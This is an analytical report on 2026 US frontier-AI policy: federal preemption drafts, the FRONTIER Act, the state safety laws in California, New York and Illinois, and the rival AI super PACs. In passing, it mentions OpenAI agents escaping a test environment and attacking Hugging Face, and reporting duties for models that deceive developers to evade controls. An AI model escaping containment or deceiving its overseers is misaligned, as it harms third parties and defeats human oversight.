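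Under the Illinois law, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, who need only be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by giving them as little trouble as possible. The law doesn't explicitly empower any state agency to write rules against this, and he doubts that Illinois could run such a complex programme for out-of-state companies. The federal draft would let CAISI set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum standards, and revoke auditors' licences. State disclosure rules have a similar weakness. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a brief, general plan, and California has no realistic way to make the company say more. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these documents.

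Bullock also argued that without a federal statute, AI companies would face ad hoc federal decisions as well as state regulation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Whether or not the danger was real, officials had improvised a form of licensing from powers meant for other purposes, and Anthropic got no due process. Bullock expects more decisions like this unless Congress legislates. The states can't prevent them, so preserving state authority doesn't protect anyone from arbitrary federal action.

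His main argument against the trade is that the draft would block new state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The state frontier laws were meant as a foundation, and as models become more dangerous, states will probably be willing to pass laws in those years that would have been impossible in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Congress might renew the preemption clause when it expires without updating the 2026 rules, so a framework that is good enough today could stay in place long after it becomes inadequate.

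The federal rules also had gaps. An auditor could find a company's safeguards inadequate, but the draft did not clearly require the company to act on the finding. The draft protected whistleblowers who reported breaches of federal law, most of whom state law already protected, but not those who reported dangerous work that was legal. The rules would depend on a Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, who has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Bullock thought it made no political sense to override child-safety laws with strong public support in exchange for a bill that had no child-safety rules.

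The objections to the June text seem decisive, mainly because the word "development" covers so much. They are weaker against the narrower deal that Bullock called "a very reasonable compromise", in which federal audit, disclosure and reporting rules would replace only state rules on the same subjects. Whether safety advocates should accept that deal depends on what they expect Congress to do afterward. They would gain a much more capable regulator and give up little if Congress kept strengthening the federal rules, but they would do better to keep the states free to act if it passed one AI law and then left the subject alone for years.

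### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, and the White House recommendations were never a bill. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and their four co-sponsors introduced the frontier part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, leaving out the titles on jobs and research. Houchin said incidents like the recent escape of OpenAI's agents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

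The sponsors had changed the draft considerably. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition includes companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan and have an independent auditor check each year that they follow it. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face tougher assessments, in which a licensed organisation judges whether their safeguards are adequate.

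Some changes address critics' objections. Developers would now have to report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted that the June draft left out deception, though the state laws include it. Assessors would also have a reason not to be lenient, because they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. The exception is an assessor that had reported the weakness, had recommended an adequate fix and could show that the developer failed to make it.

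The bill considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very risky model could therefore pass if its assessor accepted a high enough estimate of its benefits.

The sponsors also described preemption more narrowly than before, as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk rather than for AI development as a whole. If the courts read the bill that way, it would come close to Bullock's compromise, and most laws on children and chatbots would be safe from preemption. The three states' frontier laws would still be at risk, because the sponsors said they wanted to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

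The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that when the June draft came out, many observers already doubted it could leave committee, because some in the industry and the Democrats' leaders on AI opposed it.

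Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must start again under a Democratic majority. House plans from November 2026 suggest a different bargain, in which federal rules would apply everywhere but states could keep stronger laws. That would meet Carson's objection to a ceiling, but companies would have much less reason to support it because they would not get the single national rule that made preemption attractive to them. Democrats can now keep a bare moratorium off the floor, but President Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

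### The superintelligence ban

None of the bills from Obernolte and Trahan would directly slow AI development. A developer that published its plans, reported its incidents and satisfied its auditors could train models as powerful as it liked. The clearest federal proposal to restrain development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

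The Reason article argues that the ban would reach systems already in use. The breadth of the "precursor" list affects the bill's chances of passing, because a ban on current products would face opposition from the whole industry and its customers, not just the few direct opponents of a ban on technology that does not exist yet.

The ban has not become law either. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders continued to support the full ban. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

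## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress debated overriding state AI laws, three states passed the laws that safety advocates most wanted to protect. California enacted its law on frontier developers in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Legislators in California and New York had first passed stricter bills, which their governors refused to accept.

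### California's SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about the risks of their models. It cited the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about lung cancer as a warning.

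Wiener based SB 53 on that report. Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the three groups behind SB 1047, sponsored the new bill with a third group, Secure AI Project. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists dozens of supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, Common Sense Media, the state's labour federation and the University of California. Anthropic was the only large frontier developer among them. Two trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill. The state Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade association, said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, but Anthropic backed the bill and the other three appear on neither side of the list.

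The Senate first passed SB 53 37–0 in May, before the working group had reported, so the later votes better measure support for the final text. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold the Great American AI Act later copied. Most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must each publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a model causing a catastrophe and how they secure their model weights. The law defines a catastrophe using the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage as the federal draft. The model must also have contributed by giving expert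 help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

The company must then follow its framework. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

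Wiener had wanted a stronger law. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by making developers disclose when a model passed a danger threshold, according to the committee's analysis. Then, in early September, amendments meant "to address opposition concerns" weakened it. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Another amendment barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on the same risks, while California's legislators were asking Congress not to preempt the state.

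SB 53 differs even more from SB 1047. Under SB 1047, developers would have needed safeguards before they began training a model, including the ability to shut it down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards, outside auditors would have checked compliance, and courts could have ordered a company to stop. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first offence would have been roughly $10 million or more. SB 53 contains none of these provisions, but it keeps a narrower form of the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster, which depends on future funding.

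In his veto message, Newsom had objected to selecting models by their cost and computing power. SB 53 still selects them by computing power and adds a test of the developer's revenue, which the working group had advised against because small companies can build dangerous models. The trade associations pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom signed anyway, so his objection to the threshold can't have been decisive. He had also complained that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards" to large models, and SB 53 sets no standards for how safe a model must be. He said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) that the new law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive.

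### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came from two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy industry spending. Their first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as printed on 27 March, required a yearly independent audit. It also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of disaster, even if the company was obeying the law. The legislature passed the bill in June without either provision.

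The lobbying continued after the vote. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, and Bores said that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling legislators, the National Law Review reported. Tech:NYC (2025) called the session's AI bills well-intentioned but warned that they would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". Anthropic had also criticised the bill. Gounardes replied that the criticism "misses the mark" and that he had written the bill to exclude small companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Other critics predicted that developers would withhold their best models from New York, but Bores doubted that they would abandon the state with the country's third-largest economy. By December, Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending in the state on bills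 like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

In New York a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the next year. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with a near copy of SB 53. The two sides reached a stalemate before she accepted some additions. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The legislature passed the amending bill on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

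The June text is the amended print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the final text is the Senate's *S. 8828*. They differ in almost every important provision.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Main duties fall on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
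| Dangerous models | No release or use if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safeguards | Company must put appropriate safeguards in place | Company must describe its safeguards in detail and follow its own framework |
| Size of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
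| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incidents covered | Thefts, escapes, failed controls and unprompted behaviour that show a higher risk of critical harm | Mainly incidents that have already caused serious harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney general may ask a court to stop a violation | Only fines |
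| Oversight | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers |

Hochul won most of these points. But City & State credited the sponsors with keeping the 72-hour deadline, which she had wanted to extend to California's 15 days, and with securing a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The sponsors also changed the wording of the framework clause, so that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" a risk, where California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" one. The new office can write rules requiring more disclosure. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called New York's law the strongest in the country.

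The faster deadline achieves less than it seems to, because the final act covers far fewer events than the June text did. In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Under the June text, this would very likely have counted as a failure of the company's controls, and OpenAI would have had three days to report it. Under the final text, and under the California law that uses the same definition, an escape by itself counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would have had to report this one only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The final act also has no whistleblower protection of its own.

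Hochul said she made the changes for legal clarity. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was partly right, since the June text never defined an "unreasonable" risk, but vagueness doesn't explain why she cut the fines by nine-tenths. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul also granted a request that trade associations had made in California. If an unrelated company has modified a model, the original developer may state in its incident report how little it knows about what happened, according to the part of the memo printed in Davis Wright Tremaine's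 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). None of this proves that lobbying changed her mind, but the final law is much closer to what the companies wanted than to what the legislature had passed.

### Illinois adds the audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315, Mary Edly-Allen's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, 52–5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. The House also passed it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass a similar law but that many of them were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported.

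Most of the act follows its two predecessors. It uses their definitions and thresholds, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also strengthens companies' internal whistleblower channels and, like SB 53, stops local governments from regulating in the same field.

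The new provision requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 2028. Legislators had dropped this requirement from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included it. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that without such a rule "the AI companies grade their own homework", according to AnIntent. His remark shows that a safety group publicly supports the idea, but it doesn't establish who wrote the bill.

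*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm commentary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an annual audit of whether the developer complies with the act. This is narrower than the test of model safety suggested by the Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. An auditor could pass a company that had written a weak framework and followed it. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, the weakness that Bullock had pointed out. Still, companies now have to expect an outsider to check whether they follow their own published frameworks.

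The two law firms disagree about how the Illinois law affects the argument over preemption. Levi and colleagues say it adds to a patchwork of state laws, which is the industry's complaint. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the texts better, since California and New York define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in almost identical terms, and the Illinois definitions are closely similar. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline and passes the Illinois audit will meet most of the other two states' requirements.

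### Utah and Florida

Republican legislators tried to pass similar laws. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah was close to SB 53 but gave more attention to children, and he drew on advice from AI experts and child-safety groups. In his announcement, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Fiefia claimed that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported the bill, a figure that comes from the bill's own side. The unanimous committee vote showed that his colleagues did not object at first.

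White House officials had several conversations with Fiefia over the following weeks, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no change would make it acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. The memo of 12 February then went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader of the state Senate, Axios reported. Days later, Fiefia told the House about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means postponing it on the floor. The bill never got a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported.

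The memo proves that the White House opposed the bill, and the timing suggests that its opposition killed it. Progress on Utah's other AI bills supports this explanation. News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reported that bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes were still advancing in the same session. Utah's legislators were still willing to regulate AI, but they stopped the bill that put duties on frontier developers after the White House singled it out. Snider's own reasons remain unknown.

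Florida is a weaker example. Speaker Perez cited the White House's position when he kept DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" off the House floor in the regular session. DeSantis put the bill on the agenda of a special session in April 2026, and Perez refused to take it up on the first day, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). But that same morning Perez also refused to take up DeSantis's vaccine bill, which had nothing to do with the White House's view of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026) notes that the two men had long been at odds. Perez might well have blocked the AI bill even if the White House had taken no position.

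### Why some companies accepted these laws

Anthropic explained its support for SB 53 in a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted. The company would have preferred a federal law, but said powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked that the bill required disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had prescribed technical measures. It also said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed, such as publishing a safety policy and a report on each new model. The company argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on both.

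This is a good argument for the public, and it also suits Anthropic, because a company that already does the work gains when its rivals have to do it too. Complying takes little extra work, since SB 53 accepts the model reports that developers already publish if they contain the required information. Even the trade associations that opposed the final bill thanked Wiener for improving it. Their remaining complaints were mostly practical, such as the lack of a 60-day period to correct mistakes and the risk that hackers would steal the confidential summaries from the state.

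Once SB 53 was law, companies that expected more states to act had a second reason to accept it. They had an interest in making California's text the standard everywhere, especially where the alternative was a ban on releasing dangerous models. Bores said that some in the industry were trying to treat SB 53 as a ceiling, and Hochul's opening proposal would have made it one in New York. It is less clear which companies reasoned this way. Anthropic is the only one with a written endorsement in the official analysis of SB 53, and Alphabet and Meta were still lobbying on RAISE about two months after Newsom signed SB 53. Much of the industry probably accepted the law only because it was easier to live with than the likely alternatives.

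### Whether any of the laws restrains development

None of the three laws limits how powerful a model may be, and none requires a company to get state permission before training or releasing one. The release bans in SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE were the closest the California and New York legislatures came to such limits. Neither bill would have capped training, but developers would have had less reason to build a model they could not lawfully use or sell.

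The remaining limits are those a company sets for itself. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back a model that passes some danger threshold, breaking that promise is now illegal. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

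New York bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the state cannot reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

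Advocates won enforceable duties where there had been only voluntary promises. States will now receive information they had no right to before, including about models that companies have not released. Advocates won this while the White House and much of the industry were trying to stop states from legislating on AI at all. In exchange, they gave up nearly every provision that could have stopped a company from doing something dangerous. California's legislators expected to return to the subject. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers California's law covers.

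## The rival super PAC networks and their money

In August 2025, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were awaiting decisions, a group of technology investors and executives announced a fund for the midterm elections. The industry had just lost the Senate vote on the moratorium, and lobbying against state bills one at a time was slow. Campaign spending could deter many politicians at once from writing strict AI laws or voting against preemption. The cryptocurrency industry had tried this in 2024, and it seemed to have worked.

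### Crypto's method in 2024

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, built up a large fund and spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It punished candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked and helped allies and possible allies in both parties, as Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When he lost his seat, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

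Many of Fairshake's other bets were much safer. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026), who tracks technology money in politics, describes a "back the winners" strategy of spreading fairly small sums among candidates who were going to win anyway. This rewarded loyal politicians and let Fairshake claim a 91 per cent win rate, which it cited as proof of what voters wanted.

A win rate built on easy races is poor evidence that the money changed any result. But White argues that much of the industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear, and a senator who had watched Brown lose could fear the ads without proof that they had beaten him. This strategy required a fund that politicians knew about and the defeat of at least one prominent opponent. It was also vulnerable to a public failure, and in November 2026 Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat after the crypto industry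 had spent $64 million to stop him.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate vote, and announced $100 million in funding. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists its first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), a report on the launch, compared the effort to the crypto industry's earlier political spending.

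Fairshake had concentrated on Congress, but Leading the Future also planned to intervene in the states, beginning with New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, Newstalk ZB reported. New York, California and Illinois later passed the frontier laws. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called the fund a "Hail Mary pass", a last desperate attempt after the moratorium failed.

The network says it will support candidates of either party who want a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls this phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. The phrase is broad enough to cover either a bare moratorium or a bill with audits and fines, like the FRONTIER Act.

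Strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the Leading the Future network, which supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. With separate arms, the network can tell voters opposite things. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future supports, called him a "MAGA warrior".

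Supporting both parties made sense for an industry that wanted a preemption statute, because the bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. The approach also annoyed the White House. Fortune (2025) had reported at the network's launch that it would side with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, on regulation. But Vlasto had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, and White House officials feared that the money would help Democrats win back Congress, according to AlterNet's *'On the wrong side'*. One official told NBC News in October 2025 that donors should think twice.

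In March 2026, Taylor Budowich, formerly Trump's deputy chief of staff, announced that Innovation Council Action, a rival nonprofit that the White House liked better, would spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda. Fox News reported that the group had a scorecard ranking lawmakers by their support for that agenda. Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported that federal and state records showed no election spending by the group. It also reported that an officer had filed to dissolve the group in April and withdrawn the filing eleven minutes later. The group insisted that earlier reports of its plans remained accurate.

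Leading the Future's main donors kept giving despite the White House's displeasure. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave the group $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, on top of the $25 million the two men had given in 2025.

The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs ads about AI policy and does not have to name its donors. In October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Leading the Future's reported transfers to it totaled $5 million by the end of March. If the nonprofit carried out its plan, at least half the money probably came from other, unnamed donors.

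In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, attacked Build American AI for hiding its role in some of its advertising. The group's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) cites a WIRED investigation which found that Build American AI had used outside firms to recruit left-leaning influencers on TikTok and Instagram, whose followers were not told who was paying.

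Meta built its own committees instead. Fox News reported that it was backing a super PAC expected to spend about $65 million, mainly on state races. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California and shared another with Google focused on California's legislature. Much of this money will not appear in the federal totals for AI super PACs, even though state legislatures write most AI laws.

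### Public First

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, which had launched a few months earlier. Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped organise the letters against the moratorium.

Public First copied Leading the Future's division by party. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both. These super PACs get money from a nonprofit, Public First Action, so the network's donors are much harder to identify than those of Leading the Future, a super PAC that gives money to a nonprofit.

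Carson has always admitted he has less money than Leading the Future, but argues he needs less because the public agrees with him. His group wants AI companies to disclose more about their models, and it opposes preemption unless Congress passes a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It also supports AI chip export controls and rules for the most serious risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

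### What Anthropic's $40 million may pay for

Anthropic has given Public First Action $20 million twice, and news reports have often described the first gift wrongly. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The company neither mentioned nor ruled out spending on candidates' campaigns. The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates". A Bloomberg story by Birnbaum was headlined *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

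Anthropic corrected the record two months later, when a reporter asked whether its gift complied with the federal law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. This left open whether the money could go to state and local races.

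When Anthropic announced its second $20 million gift to Public First Action on 21 July, it wrote that the group could not use either gift to help or hurt a candidate at any level of government, and that both were solely for public education and policy work (Anthropic, 2026). In that statement, Anthropic did not say whether the wider restriction had applied to the first gift from the beginning.

Anthropic's $40 million therefore cannot lawfully fund ads that tell voters whom to elect, at least if Public First Action honours the terms, but it can fund quite similar ones. Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer pointed out that such ads do not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because they don't tell anyone how to vote.

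Anthropic's gifts may also let Public First Action spend more of other donors' money on elections. Tax rules generally require a 501(c)(4) to keep election work below half of its spending, so each dollar of Anthropic's money that the group spends on education allows it to spend almost a dollar from other donors on campaigns. This would respect Anthropic's restriction, but the company's gifts could still affect elections indirectly.

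Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May with no such restriction, so the super PAC may spend it for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The company has also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political committee that can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

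The confusion probably helped Public First. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing made the group look like a credible counterweight, gave politicians some confidence that it would defend them and may have attracted other donors. Fairshake's method had worked similarly, because politicians reacted to money they expected to be spent. Transformer's conclusion in April that Public First might be a "paper tiger" proved too harsh. By mid-July the group's super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races, compared with Leading the Future's $23.5 million, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign spending.

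### Money claimed, received and spent

A large fund can frighten politicians before anyone spends it, so both networks had reason to announce the biggest totals they could. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives a combined total of more than $200 million in July, based on the groups' own claims. By the end of June, the groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates.

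At the end of 2025, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million, but their super PACs reported $50.8 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million, which made up almost all of the reported money. The $125 million includes money raised by nonprofits, which do not file these reports, and may also include pledges that donors had not yet paid.

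The table draws on Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* for the spring filings and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* for the summer filings. The October figures come from Sledge's analysis, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The final balance comes from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

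| Network and date | Claimed by the network | Received, from filings | Spent on races | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, 31 December 2025 | $125 million raised | $50.8 million since launch | – | $49.6 million |
| Leading the Future, 31 March 2026 | Over $140 million raised | $25 million in the quarter | – | About $51 million (main super PAC only) |
| Leading the Future, 30 June 2026 | – | – | $23.5 million by mid-July | $31.5 million (main super PAC only) |
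| Leading the Future, 26 October 2026 | – | – | $7.4 million on the general election | $34 million at its last report |
| Leading the Future, 5 November 2026 | – | – | About $10 million on the general election | Just over $20 million |
| Public First, 31 March 2026 | Over $50 million held by the nonprofit | – | $3.5 million by mid-April | About $2.8 million |
| Public First, 30 June 2026 | Over $80 million raised | At least $13 million in the quarter | $16.6 million by mid-July | About $2.1 million |
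| Public First, 26 October 2026 | – | – | $1.1 million on the general election | – |

The figures for Public First's receipts and cash cover only its super PACs, and the receipts exclude transfers between them. Most of the $13 million came from Public First's own nonprofit. The general-election totals exclude the primaries, on which the two networks together spent $50.7 million.

Leading the Future's fundraising seems to have slowed after March. Its main super PAC began the second quarter with about $51 million, transferred $20 million to its two party arms, and ended the quarter with $31.5 million. Any new donations that quarter therefore did little more than cover its other costs.

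Claims about Public First's money are harder to check because Public First Action does not have to report when donations arrive or who sends them. In June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million had arrived in ten days. Carson's organisation attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that none of it came from Anthropic.

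### Hidden vendors and hidden donors

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed an FEC complaint against the super PACs Think Big and American Mission. The complaint is about where the money went after the super PACs received it, though some summaries refer to money "routed through Delaware corporations", which sounds like a way of hiding donors.

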